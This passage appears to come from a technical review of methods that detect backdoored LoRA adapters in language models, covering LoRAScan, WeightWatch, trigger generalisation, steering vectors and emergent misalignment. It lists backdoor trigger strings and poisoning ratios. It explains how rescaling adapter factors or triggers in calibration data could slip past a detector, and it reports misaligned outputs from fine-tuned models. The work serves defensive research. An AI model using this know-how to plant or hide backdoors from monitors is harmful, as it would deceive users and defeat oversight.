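The results for Arrow, SpectR and MASS support a relative use of read scores, in which several adapters compete for the same input. A detector for one adapter has to make an absolute decision about each prompt. These are different problems because different sources of variation cancel. As a simple model, suppose the score of adapter i on prompt p is

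score = aᵢ + bₚ + mᵢₚ,

where aᵢ is high for adapters that respond strongly to everything, bₚ is high for prompts that drive most adapters, and mᵢₚ measures how well the two match. When adapters compete on one prompt, bₚ is the same for all of them and cannot affect the order. When one adapter is scored on many prompts, aᵢ is constant but bₚ varies.

Suppose a library has one adapter for invoices and one for poetry. An invoice scores 5 on the invoice adapter and 4 on the poetry adapter, while a poem in unusual spelling scores 8 and 10. Ranking the adapters by score assigns both texts correctly. But any threshold on the invoice adapter low enough to catch the invoice also flags the poem, so these scores can choose between the adapters but can't reliably detect invoices.

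Ranking has the opposite weakness, because some adapter always has the highest score. A soup recipe would go to whichever of the two adapters scored higher, although neither was trained on recipes. This is acceptable in a router if the chosen adapter does little harm, but in a monitor, the highest score isn't evidence that the behaviour is active. LoRAtorio chooses as many adapters as the prompt has concepts, so it doesn't have to decide whether any adapter applies, and it leaves a version with a similarity threshold to future work. MASS uses a threshold, but *Model Merging* lists settings with unseen tasks as a direction for further research.

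A detector can gain some of the advantage of ranking by scoring the same prompt on several unrelated adapters at the same sites and subtracting their average from the adapter's own score. This removes bₚ to the extent that unusual prompts affect all the adapters' scores alike. The difference still needs a threshold, and setting one with a known detection rate requires the adapter's scores on prompts that activate its behaviour as well as on ordinary ones. ROME has a reference point for activation because its construction makes f equal to 1 for the edited subject. An ordinary adapter has no such reference point, and a router's accuracy does not provide one because it depends only on the order of the scores.

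## Backdoored adapters: how well the scores pick out trigger prompts

When a backdoored adapter is built for research, its developer knows which prompts should activate it, unlike with an ordinary adapter. Testers can therefore add the trigger to some prompts, leave it out of others, and count how often a score distinguishes the two. LoRAScan and WeightWatch have both been tested this way. LoRAScan measures the output of the down-projection A, on the input side of the update. WeightWatch measures how closely the residual stream aligns with the update's write directions.

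### The BackdoorLLM adapters

The developers of both detectors used LoRA adapters from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoored language models. These adapters are trained on prompts with and without a trigger. The training data for making Llama 2 7B comply with harmful requests, for example, has 400 requests with the trigger, each followed by a harmful answer, and 400 without it, each followed by a refusal. Other adapters make the model refuse harmless requests, or express negative sentiment, when the trigger is present.

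| Attack | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" at a random position |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" at the start |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start |
| MTBA | Any one of these three strings |
| CTBA | All three strings, at separate positions |

The five attacks use three trigger strings between them. VPI (virtual prompt injection) originally used a whole topic as its trigger, but here it uses a fixed phrase. A detector that catches this version may fail to recognise a topic.

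Some of the original backdoors barely worked. The Sleeper adapter that Li and colleagues trained to make Llama 2 7B express negative sentiment succeeded on only 5 per cent of trigger prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the benchmark's evaluation code had left out the model's prompt template, which may partly explain such low figures. The backdoors in LoRAScan's tests were much stronger. Without a defence, they produced the sentiment and refusal behaviours on every trigger prompt.

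Trigger examples make up half of the data in the Llama 2 jailbreaking case, but a backdoor can work with far fewer. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained an adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, inputs that try to override an application's instructions. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the adapter label every injection as benign when the trigger was present. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 96 per cent. With ten poisoned examples, the trigger worked less than 2 per cent of the time. It is unclear whether a backdoor learned from 4 per cent of the data drives the read directions as strongly as one learned from half of it.

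### How LoRAScan scores a prompt

Obidov and colleagues designed LoRAScan around three hypotheses: that a backdoor shows up in the down-projection's output, that a trigger raises that output at a few tokens rather than throughout the prompt, and that the effect is clearest at the few insertion sites that vary least on clean prompts.

At each site, let M be the largest size of the down-projection's output over the prompt's tokens, and let m be the mean size. The site's score is

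s = M log(1 + M/m).

With natural logarithms, a peaked prompt with M = 6 and m = 1 scores 6 × log 7, or 11.7. A flat prompt with M = 1.2 and the same mean scores 1.2 × log 2.2, or 0.95. The score depends on height as well as concentration, so tripling the output at every token of the flat prompt triples its score to 2.8, although the profile is just as flat. A topic that slightly raises the output at every token could therefore also raise the score, but much less than a sharp peak would.

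The rest of the method works as follows:

1. Compute s at every site for 40 clean prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and record each site's mean and standard deviation.
2. Keep the 5 per cent of sites with the smallest standard deviations. For an adapter with seven matrices in each of 32 layers, that is 11 sites out of 224.
3. Score a prompt by standardising s at each of these sites and averaging the results.
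4. Set the threshold 4.45 median absolute deviations above the median score of the 40 prompts.

If a prompt scores above the threshold, LoRAScan rejects it before the model starts to answer. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and checking a prompt took about 30 milliseconds.

### What LoRAScan caught and missed

Obidov and colleagues tested 75 adapters, one for each combination of five models, five attacks and three behaviours. Overall, the detector rejected 98.49 per cent of 12,475 trigger prompts and passed 96.59 per cent of 12,475 clean ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of trigger prompts rejected, then the percentage of clean prompts passed.

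| Model | Jailbreaking | Negative sentiment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.0 / 99.2 | 95.2 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 99.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.2 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 92.7 | 100.0 / 96.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.6 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 93.3 | 97.4 / 95.6 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 94.9 / 99.4 | 95.1 / 95.6 | 100.0 / 95.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 96.2 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 97.8 | 100.0 / 96.5 |

Detection rates are high for all three behaviours, as expected if the score responds to the trigger and not to the answer. ConfGuard, a detector that looks for unusually confident stretches in the answer, caught every refusal backdoor but at most 39 per cent of the trigger prompts in any other cell.

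Each cell pools five adapters, one per attack, and the paper gives no breakdown by attack. In the OpenChat sentiment cell, LoRAScan missed 49 of 1,000 trigger prompts. If all 49 belonged to the same attack, it would have missed nearly a quarter of that adapter's 200 trigger prompts. The published standard error of 0.11 points for the overall detection rate is too small, because it was calculated as if the prompts were independent, but they share three trigger strings and 75 adapters.

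Much of this performance might come from recognising odd text. ONION, a detector that uses only the text and checks whether deleting a word makes the rest more fluent, caught 72 per cent of the trigger prompts and passed 94 per cent of the clean ones. LoRAScan did far better, but all 75 adapters in the test were backdoored. The results don't show whether it would also flag "BadMagic" on an adapter that had never learned the trigger, or an equally strange but harmless string on a backdoored adapter.

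#### Triggers and behaviour

The jailbreaking results can be used to check whether the score predicts the behaviour or only the trigger. Without a defence, the adapted models complied with 87 per cent of the 2,475 harmful requests that contained the trigger. Converted into counts, the published percentages imply that LoRAScan missed 65 of these requests and that the models complied with 58 of them (89 per cent). The models would have complied with 2,088 (87 per cent) of the 2,410 requests that LoRAScan rejected. Among prompts with a trigger, a low score therefore did not indicate that the backdoor would fail, although 65 cases are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

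DeepSeek also complied with 122 of 495 harmful requests that contained no trigger, and LoRAScan flagged none of the 122, so a low score did not guarantee a safe answer. Obidov and colleagues attribute these answers to weak safety training in the underlying model, so missing them is not a fault in a backdoor detector.

### Comparing the input and output sides

Obidov and colleagues compared the down-projection's output with the up-projection's, and this is the most direct evidence that the input side of an update is useful. The table gives their full results for each choice of sites, listing trigger prompts rejected, then clean prompts passed.

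| Sites monitored | Down-projection | Up-projection |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiest 5% | 98.49 / 96.59 | 92.26 / 96.64 |
| All sites | 81.24 / 97.73 | 75.22 / 97.75 |
| Random 5% | 54.94 / 98.46 | 47.56 / 98.53 |
| First layer | 48.22 / 98.86 | 40.44 / 98.77 |
| Last layer | 12.36 / 98.28 | 12.46 / 98.32 |

The down-projection detected 6 to 8 percentage points more of the triggers in every row except the last, where the two were equal. The clean pass rates in each row are almost identical, so a looser threshold can't explain the gap.

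The two outputs contain the same information if B has full rank, but their lengths weight the r numbers from A differently.

Suppose that r = 2, so the down-projection outputs two numbers, and that B multiplies the first by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. On clean prompts, the first number is between 1 and 3 and the second is close to zero, so the down-projection's output has a length of about 1 to 3 and the up-projection's output has a length of about 10 to 30. If a trigger produces the numbers (2, 4), the down-projection's output has a length of 4.5, well above its clean range, while the up-projection's output has a length of 20.4, in the middle of its clean range.

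Refactoring the adapter can remove this advantage. If the publisher multiplies the first row of A by 10 and divides the first column of B by 10, the clean range on the input side becomes 10 to 30. The trigger then gives a length of 20.4 on the input side too, which is within that range, so the detector would miss it. Standardising each site doesn't help, because it cancels only a factor common to all r numbers.

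The 98.49 per cent therefore applies to the factors as training left them. In ordinary LoRA training, A usually stays close to its random starting values, so its rows have similar lengths and are almost perpendicular. The length of Ax is then roughly proportional to the length of the activation's projection onto the row space of A, with every direction weighted equally. If that holds here, the experiment suggests that equal weights separate these triggers better than weighting by gain. Computing the score with an orthonormal basis for the row space would test this.

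If A has barely moved from its starting values, a new random matrix of the same shape might detect the triggers equally well. The score would then peak at the trigger because the activation there is unusual, which could be due to the base model or an earlier update, and not because this site's A learned a relevant direction. Scoring the same activations with random matrices would test this, but Obidov and colleagues report no such control. Their results show that the input side is a good place to look for these triggers, but not that training A is the reason.

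#### Steady sites and sharp peaks

The choice of sites mattered more than the choice of side. Moving from a random 5 per cent of sites to the steadiest 5 per cent raised detection by 44 points. The false-alarm rate also rose, from 1.5 to 3.4 per cent, so part of the gain comes from a looser threshold, but probably not most of it. Obidov and colleagues say they chose steady sites because even a small shift there amounts to many standard deviations.

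The evidence for sharp peaks is weaker. In all 75 adapters, s was typically higher for trigger prompts than for clean ones, with a median ratio of 1.78. But s is proportional to the size of the activations, so activations that were 78 per cent larger at every token would give the same ratio without any peak. The paper doesn't compare s with the plain maximum and the plain mean on the same prompts, which would be needed to show that concentration matters.

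### WeightWatch and the output side

WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, checks for the update's effect after it has reached the residual stream. It flags a prompt if any token's cosine similarity with a monitored write direction falls outside the range seen in calibration. This bounds the false-positive rate at about 2t/n for t directions and n calibration samples.

The theoretical argument about training on one repeated input concerns the read direction, not the write direction. The write direction need not resemble the input, but it can still reveal that the update has responded. Suppose the update has a gain of 2 and the trigger's activation has a dot product of 3 with the read direction, so the update adds 6 units along the write direction. If the residual stream has length 20 and already has 1 unit along that direction, its cosine with the write direction rises from 0.05 to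 0.33. If the stream has length 200, the cosine rises only from 0.005 to 0.035. The strength of the signal therefore depends on what other layers have written as well as on the read component.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested three groups of backdoored models: five BackdoorLLM adapters, full fine-tunes they trained themselves, and five models that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning. In every case, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. They calibrated on about 50,000 real and synthetic chats and held out a tenth to measure false positives.

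| Model and attack | Trigger prompts flagged before the answer | Flagged once the answer is included | False positives on held-out chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, BadNets | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.36% |
| LoRA, CTBA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.38% |
| LoRA, MTBA | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA, Sleeper | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.42% |
| LoRA, VPI | 97.0% | 100.0% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tunes, BadNets | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.56% |
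| Full fine-tunes, CTBA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tunes, MTBA | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning, single trigger | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

These figures don't show whether WeightWatch is better or worse than LoRAScan, because the two tests use different models, prompts and thresholds.

Monitoring directions separately matters because fine-tuning can change a model in several ways at once. On one poisoned model, Zhong and Raghunathan caught only 12 per cent of trigger prompts by measuring the total activation difference. The same measure flagged 72 per cent of harmful requests without the trigger, probably because safety training had changed the activations more than the backdoor had. On another poisoned model, a single write direction in an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without, whether or not the request was harmful. That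 direction ranked only twelfth by gain, so a monitor that kept the top ten would have dropped it.

#### Why the multi-trigger adapter was harder

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 27 per cent on the MTBA adapter to common trigger words, such as "2024", in the calibration chats. A minimum–maximum range is especially vulnerable because a single calibration chat that activates the backdoor can widen the range enough to hide every later use. The explanation also fits the high scores for Sleeper and VPI, whose triggers use the same common words in longer phrases that ordinary chats rarely include.

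The adapter retrained with rare triggers still reached only 53 per cent, but several triggers alone don't defeat the method. The MTBA full fine-tunes each had two rare triggers, and WeightWatch flagged every trigger prompt at all nine checkpoints from step 300 onwards. It missed trigger prompts only at steps 100 and 200, before the backdoor had fully formed.

Training data may be part of the explanation. The retrained adapter, which used BackdoorLLM's dataset, gave somewhat incoherent answers. An earlier set of full fine-tunes on that dataset had the same problem, and WeightWatch flagged only 38 per cent of their CTBA trigger prompts and 47 per cent of their MTBA ones before the model answered. These rates rose to 100 and 93 per cent after Zhong and Raghunathan regenerated the data and retrained the models, so the detector's measured performance can depend heavily on how the test backdoors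 were trained.

The checkpoints also show that the update can distinguish trigger prompts before the backdoor works reliably. The backdoors in the full fine-tunes didn't work reliably until roughly step 250, but WeightWatch already flagged every BadNets and CTBA trigger prompt at step 100.

#### Unlearned topics

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to suppress a topic. The condition for suppression is a broad topic instead of a fixed string, so these tests are closer to detecting a narrow fine-tune. For calibration, they used about 30,000 chats from which they had removed the suppressed topic.

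| Model | What training suppressed | Flagged before the answer | Flagged with the answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Facts about Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The low rate for Zephyr-RMU seems to come more from the threshold than from the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried removing each flagged direction from the activations while the model answered. With the normal ranges, this recovered 26 per cent of the accuracy the model had lost on biology questions. When they narrowed the ranges by ignoring the most extreme 0.1 per cent of calibration values at each end, it recovered 77 per cent, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.94 to 8.54 per cent. The directions were evidently relevant to many questions whose values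 had stayed within the normal ranges.

### Triggers that are broader than intended

The tests of LoRAScan and WeightWatch define a backdoor prompt as one that contains the attacker's exact trigger. Lelle shows that the model may learn a broader trigger. The Qwen adapter was trained with the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Once the backdoor was fully established, references to other RFCs activated it 96 per cent of the time on average, but similarly structured citations of other kinds of standard activated it only 17 per cent of the time. Llama 3.2 1B learned a different cue from the same trigger. Prefixes that began with a lowercase "per" activated the backdoor 90 per cent of the time, and other prefixes did so 5 per cent of the time.

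This makes false alarms harder to count. If an ordinary message to the Llama classifier happens to begin with "per", the backdoor may well be active, but a test that looks for the exact trigger would count a flag on that message as a false alarm. A better test would run each prompt with the adapter on and off and label it by what the model does. This would also catch prompts that contain the trigger but don't produce the behaviour.

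When Lelle used the longer trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the broader cue the model learned was a case-sensitive combination of several words. The model still responded when the verb or the ending changed, but not to prefixes from any of the other categories tested. A detector's test set should therefore include near variants of each trigger, because a detector that catches the exact string may miss other inputs that activate the backdoor.

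Lelle also tested where the backdoor operates by replacing activations at chosen matrices. Replacing them at the last MLP matrix in the middle and later layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73 to 3 per cent, while replacing them at the attention value matrices had little effect. LoRAScan chooses sites that are steady on clean prompts, so its sites may respond to the trigger without contributing much to the behaviour. That is acceptable for detecting a known kind of trigger, but it is another reason not to treat a high score as a measure of the behaviour.

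### Screening whole adapters

A prompt-level monitor is more useful if there is already reason to suspect the adapter. The classifier that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained on singular values was perfect in their tests, but later evidence suggests that weight statistics depend heavily on the training setup. Lelle measured how much the size of the update varied between matrices, and this separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On the 7B version, the same measure ranked a backdoored adapter above a clean one only 65 per cent of the time, because the random seed affected it more than the number of poisoned examples did. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

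Lelle had more success with a test that adds various prefixes to prompts and checks whether any of them change the adapter's decisions. The same thresholds worked across model sizes and families. On a set of 34 adapters, the test separated backdoored from clean ones perfectly when some prefixes resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83 to 87 per cent of backdoored adapters with no false positives. The method suits a classifier with two possible answers, where changed decisions are easy to count. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because almost any prefix changes the wording of an answer.

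### What a flag is worth

LoRAScan flagged 3.41 per cent of clean prompts instead of the intended 0.1 per cent. This probably didn't happen because the test prompts differed in type from the calibration prompts, which came from Alpaca. The false-alarm rate was 4.0 per cent in the sentiment and refusal tests and 1.0 per cent in the jailbreaking tests. In the original benchmark, the sentiment and refusal prompts also come from Alpaca, so if Obidov and colleagues kept those test sets, the threshold did worst on the kind of prompt it was calibrated for.

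The practical cost depends on how rare the trigger is. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains it. Among a million prompts:

- 100 contain the trigger, and LoRAScan flags 100 × 0.9849, or about 98 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and it flags 999,900 × 0.0341, or about 34,097 of them.
- The share of flags that are real is 98.5/(98.5 + 34,097), or 0.29 per cent.

So only about one flag in 350 is real. The intended false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 11 would be real. For half of all flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate that low would require about 30,000 clean prompts without a single alarm. These figures assume that the adapter has a backdoor, since every flag on a harmless adapter is false.

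A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the published results cover only one threshold, so the number of triggers a stricter one would miss is unknown. A curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate would be much more useful for deployment, especially at false-alarm rates below 0.1 per cent. None of these results establishes that either detector is robust to an adversary who trains an adapter to evade it.

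When only one flag in 350 is real, reviewing flags by hand is unattractive, and so is rejecting one ordinary request in 29. An operator who trusts the base model can instead answer flagged prompts with the adapter switched off. A false alarm then loses only the adapter's benefit on that prompt, and a true alarm removes the update that carries the backdoor. Retraining is less predictable. Obidov and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on clean data cut the rate at which triggers produced the backdoor behaviours from 97 to 9 per cent, but raised the rate of the same behaviours on clean prompts from 3 to 8 per cent. Switching the adapter off for single prompts avoids that side effect, and it makes a false-alarm rate of a few per cent tolerable where the adapter is a convenience that the application can work without.

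## Narrow and conditional fine-tunes: updates that act on nearly every input

The backdoored adapters that LoRAScan and WeightWatch detected were trained on prompts with and without a trigger, so training penalised the behaviour on ordinary prompts. Narrow fine-tuning data often lacks this contrast. If every training example is about baking, an adapter that pushes all answers towards baking fits the data as well as one that does so only for baking prompts. The detector fails mainly on adapters of the first kind, which respond about equally to every prompt, so their read scores are little help in predicting when the behaviour will appear.

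### How an update can add a constant vector

As with centring, write each activation as x = μ + z, where μ is the average activation at an insertion site over ordinary prompts. Then

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔWz.

The constant term ΔWμ is the update's average output, and ΔWz is the variation around it. If ΔWμ is much longer than ΔWz usually is, the update is always on, and running the adapter is almost the same as adding one fixed vector. Researchers call such a vector a steering vector when they deliberately add it to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

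Narrow training data can easily produce an update that acts on nearly every input. One step of gradient descent on the full matrix changes it by −η Σ g xᵀ, where η is the learning rate, x is the layer's input activation and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Suppose that activations average μ on ordinary prompts and μ + d on baking prompts, with d perpendicular to μ. If every training example is a baking prompt and pulls the layer's output in the same direction, the sum is roughly proportional to g(μ + d)ᵀ, and the update's effect on an activation is proportional to the activation's dot product with μ + d. If the squared lengths of μ and d are 80 and 5, this dot product averages 80 on ordinary prompts and 85 on baking prompts, a difference of only about 6 per cent.

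Now suppose that half the data is ordinary text, which pulls the output back when the update starts to push ordinary answers towards baking. If this pull is as strong as the push from the other half, the shared part μ cancels, as it does for a backdoor trained on matched prompts. The update then responds only to d, and the averages are 0 and 5. In practice the cancellation is only partial, but the calculation suggests that an update becomes selective only when its training data includes examples that counteract its effect on other inputs.

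### Traces of narrow training on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a constant component in many narrow fine-tunes (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). They studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of general text and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

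The samples were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average differences still carried information about it. When Minder and colleagues added a scaled copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. They also gave these results to an AI agent that could send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation data. An always-on update can help identify what a model was trained on, even if it can't be used to pick out the prompts that activate the fine-tuned behaviour.

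Minder and colleagues think the constant shift is a form of overfitting. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, so the shift had been reducing it. On general text, the loss fell in two of the three. In the third, it rose slightly, by about as much as when they made the same replacement along control directions.

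Adding 4,000 unrelated, general samples to 40,000 training documents greatly reduced the traces, as expected from the baking example, and with 80,000 general samples the steering results were close to baseline. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. These measurements are averages over the combined effect of all earlier layers, so they don't show which insertion site produces the constant part or how large that part is compared with the variation.

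### Adapters that work like steering vectors

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked at the outputs of individual adapters. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing conclusions that no single training example states. For instance, a model trained to pick the risky option in many scenarios may later describe itself as a risk-taker. Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters for Gemma 3 12B, some of which modified only the last MLP matrix of a single layer.

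One experiment compared the vectors that a single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of a French and Spanish fleet. The absolute cosine similarity was close to 1 for almost all of the 780 pairs of vectors.

This is weaker evidence for a constant vector than it seems, because taking the absolute value counts opposite directions as agreement, and a cosine ignores length. All of a rank-one adapter's outputs lie along a single vector u, so it would score exactly 1 on every pair even if it responded strongly to a secret trigger and barely to anything else. The result shows that a rank-64 adapter used essentially one write direction on these tokens, but the amount it added could still have varied.

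A better test is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector, which Wang and colleagues obtained by averaging the adapter's output. When they added this vector in early layers, it also produced out-of-context reasoning on a task where the model had to work out the function 3x + 2 from examples, though less reliably than the adapter. Steering vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on every task except the backdoor task. For the tasks about functions and cities, however, they added the trained vector only at the tokens of a codename, so their choice of tokens supplied a condition that a vector added at every token would lack.

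Fixed vectors also appear in subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers written by another model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when a steering vector had influenced the data, the student's activations shifted along the same vector. The similarity between the shift and the vector passed 0.5 for every trait within 1,000 training steps. With full fine-tuning, it was lower but still above 0.3.

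*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a layer changes only what the layer adds to the residual stream, while steering after the layer acts on the whole stream. The two methods can therefore express different functions when the shift depends on the activation, but they are equivalent when the shift is constant.

### How a constant vector can have a conditional effect

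An update that adds the same vector to every prompt can cause a behaviour on only some of them, because later layers are non-linear. Suppose a rank-one update with a gain of 2 adds an amount s along a direction that a later neuron reads. The neuron outputs max(0, c + s − 5), where c is 3 for prompts about money and 0 for other prompts.

| Prompt | v·x | s | c | Neuron without the update | Neuron with the update |
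|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about savings | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Request for a soup recipe | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If this neuron makes the model recommend risky shares, the fine-tuned model will recommend them only when the prompt is about money. But the read component is 2 whether or not the prompt is about money. The condition comes from the base model, through c and the neuron's threshold, so no score based on the read component can detect when it is met.

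The non-linear step can even be in the same layer as the update. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), each adapter is a rank-one update to an MLP matrix whose output the layer multiplies, entry by entry, by a gate. With read vector a and write vector b, the change in the layer's output is

(a·x) W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ b),

where σ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The activation x appears twice. Even if a·x is constant, the gate σ(W_gate x) changes with the prompt, and so can the vector that reaches the residual stream.

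Wang and colleagues found that a constant vector could implement a backdoor that makes a model choose risky options when a trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. They trained a single vector and added it to the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was there. With the vector added, the model's accuracy on new prompts of the same kind was close to 100 per cent.

They propose that the vector changes the last token's queries in later layers so that they match keys at the trigger, as an update to a query matrix can. The backdoor stopped working when they replaced that token's queries with the base model's in all layers, though they call this evidence preliminary. If an adapter added such a vector at its only insertion site, no read score could reveal the trigger, because the later layers would have no update to monitor.

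It's not clear that ordinary training produces backdoors of this kind. The steering vector replaced an adapter, and the cosine comparison left out the adapter trained on the backdoor task. LoRAScan's high detection rates suggest that adapters with fixed trigger strings usually respond to those strings.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow bad data. In the original demonstration, a model trained to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single rank-one adapter can produce the effect, and researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so widely.

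Always-on updates can partly explain this misbehaviour, since adding a fixed vector is enough to cause some of it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. The adapted model gave misaligned answers 18.8 per cent of the time. They then subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, and added the difference to the original chat model's activations. When added in the middle layers, the difference made as many as 50 per cent of answers misaligned.

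One training example can be enough to find a suitable vector. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky optimised four vectors, each to make a coding model write one piece of malicious code. Each vector also led to harmful answers to general questions when another vector was added to suppress refusals. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used words containing "surveil" in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and in none without steering. The cosine similarities between the four vectors were only 0.22 to 0.37, so many directions seem to work.

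Vectors extracted from trained adapters only partly reproduce the effect. For single-layer adapters trained on insecure code, an extracted vector large enough to match the adapter's misalignment makes the answers less coherent than the adapter's own. This may be because the misalignment depends on several layers, or on the part of the update's output that varies between prompts.

The write side is easier to study in a single rank-one adapter, which always adds the same direction and varies only the amount. Soligo and colleagues found that this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Removing the component along that difference from the adapter's write vector cut misalignment by 30 per cent, while removing it from the residual stream at the same layer cut misalignment by 76 per cent. Later layers apparently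 turn quite different vectors into similar behaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts had moderate to high overlap, as expected if the update were mostly always-on. Yet misalignment varied from question to question, and activations from before the fine-tuning could predict the misalignment scores afterwards. This fits the savings example, in which the base model determines where a constant push takes effect.

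### What nine rank-one adapters read

The strongest evidence against a purely constant vector comes from a model with nine rank-one adapters, each on the last MLP matrix of a different layer. Soligo and colleagues trained it on the same bad medical advice. It gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.25 per cent of the time. Each adapter's read component is a single number at every token.

They sorted the model's answers into four groups by whether they were aligned and whether they were medical, then trained logistic regressions on the nine numbers to tell pairs of groups apart. Average accuracy was above 60 per cent for every pair and highest, at 69 per cent, for aligned versus misaligned medical answers.

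Next, they repeated the regressions on the tokens that mattered most to the difference between the chat model and the fine-tuned model. In separating medical from non-medical misaligned answers, only the adapters in layers 21 and 23 had coefficients well away from zero. In separating misaligned from aligned non-medical answers, the adapters with such coefficients were in layers 15, 16, 17, 22, 28 and 29. They then amplified or reversed each set of adapters and counted the results.

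| Change | Misaligned answers | Medical content |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify the six "general" adapters | 52% | No misaligned answers about medicine |
| Amplify the two "medical" adapters | 75% | 7.7% of answers medically misaligned |
| Amplify the two, reverse the six | 13% | 30% of answers discuss medicine |

Without these changes, only 1 per cent of answers were about medicine, so the separation is real. It is incomplete, though, because amplifying the two medical adapters mostly produced misalignment unrelated to medicine. Amplifying an adapter also tests what it writes, so only the regressions are evidence about what it reads.

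The nine numbers would make a weak detector. If the two groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread, 69 per cent accuracy means their averages are about one standard deviation apart. A threshold with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would then catch about 9 per cent of the misaligned cases. Averaging over an entire answer might do better. But the numbers come from the answers, so they may reflect misaligned text the model has already written, and a prompt detector has to work before the model starts writing.

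The regressions also can't rule out an always-on update. A logistic regression has an intercept, which absorbs any constant part of its inputs. For example, if an adapter's number is 10.2 on medical text and 9.8 elsewhere, with little noise, a regression separates the two perfectly, even though the adapter adds almost the same vector to both. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the variation is large enough to affect the behaviour.

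### Adapters that respond selectively

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, also examined which inputs rank-one updates respond to. They trained one update for each of the seven attention and MLP matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B, using 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. Together, the updates recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the benchmark gain from full fine-tuning.

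Many of the adapter's 448 numbers peaked on recognisable text. One was highest on the word "Wait", where the model reconsiders its reasoning, and another on single-letter variables in mathematics. An AI classifier rated 22 per cent of the numbers as having one clear meaning, a rate similar to that of neurons in the original model. These ratings use the 64 contexts with the strongest activations, all from the training data. They would be the same even if each number had a large constant part, and they don't show how the adapter behaves on unrelated text. Ward and colleagues also tried to steer the model with individual directions, but they needed more than 50 times the normal activation for a noticeable effect and call the results inconclusive.

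A single read direction can be highly selective if training requires it. The rank-one adapters in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* are trojans, many of them triggered by a theme. They fired on 125 of 128 new trigger prompts and on only 38 of 1,920 control sentences.

An adapter can also be selective by design. Ordinary LoRA applies no cut-off to the entries of Ax, but *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a variant that sets negative entries to zero and keeps only the k largest of the rest. Each row of A then acts as a condition for adding the matching column of B.

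### Safety training as a conditional fine-tune

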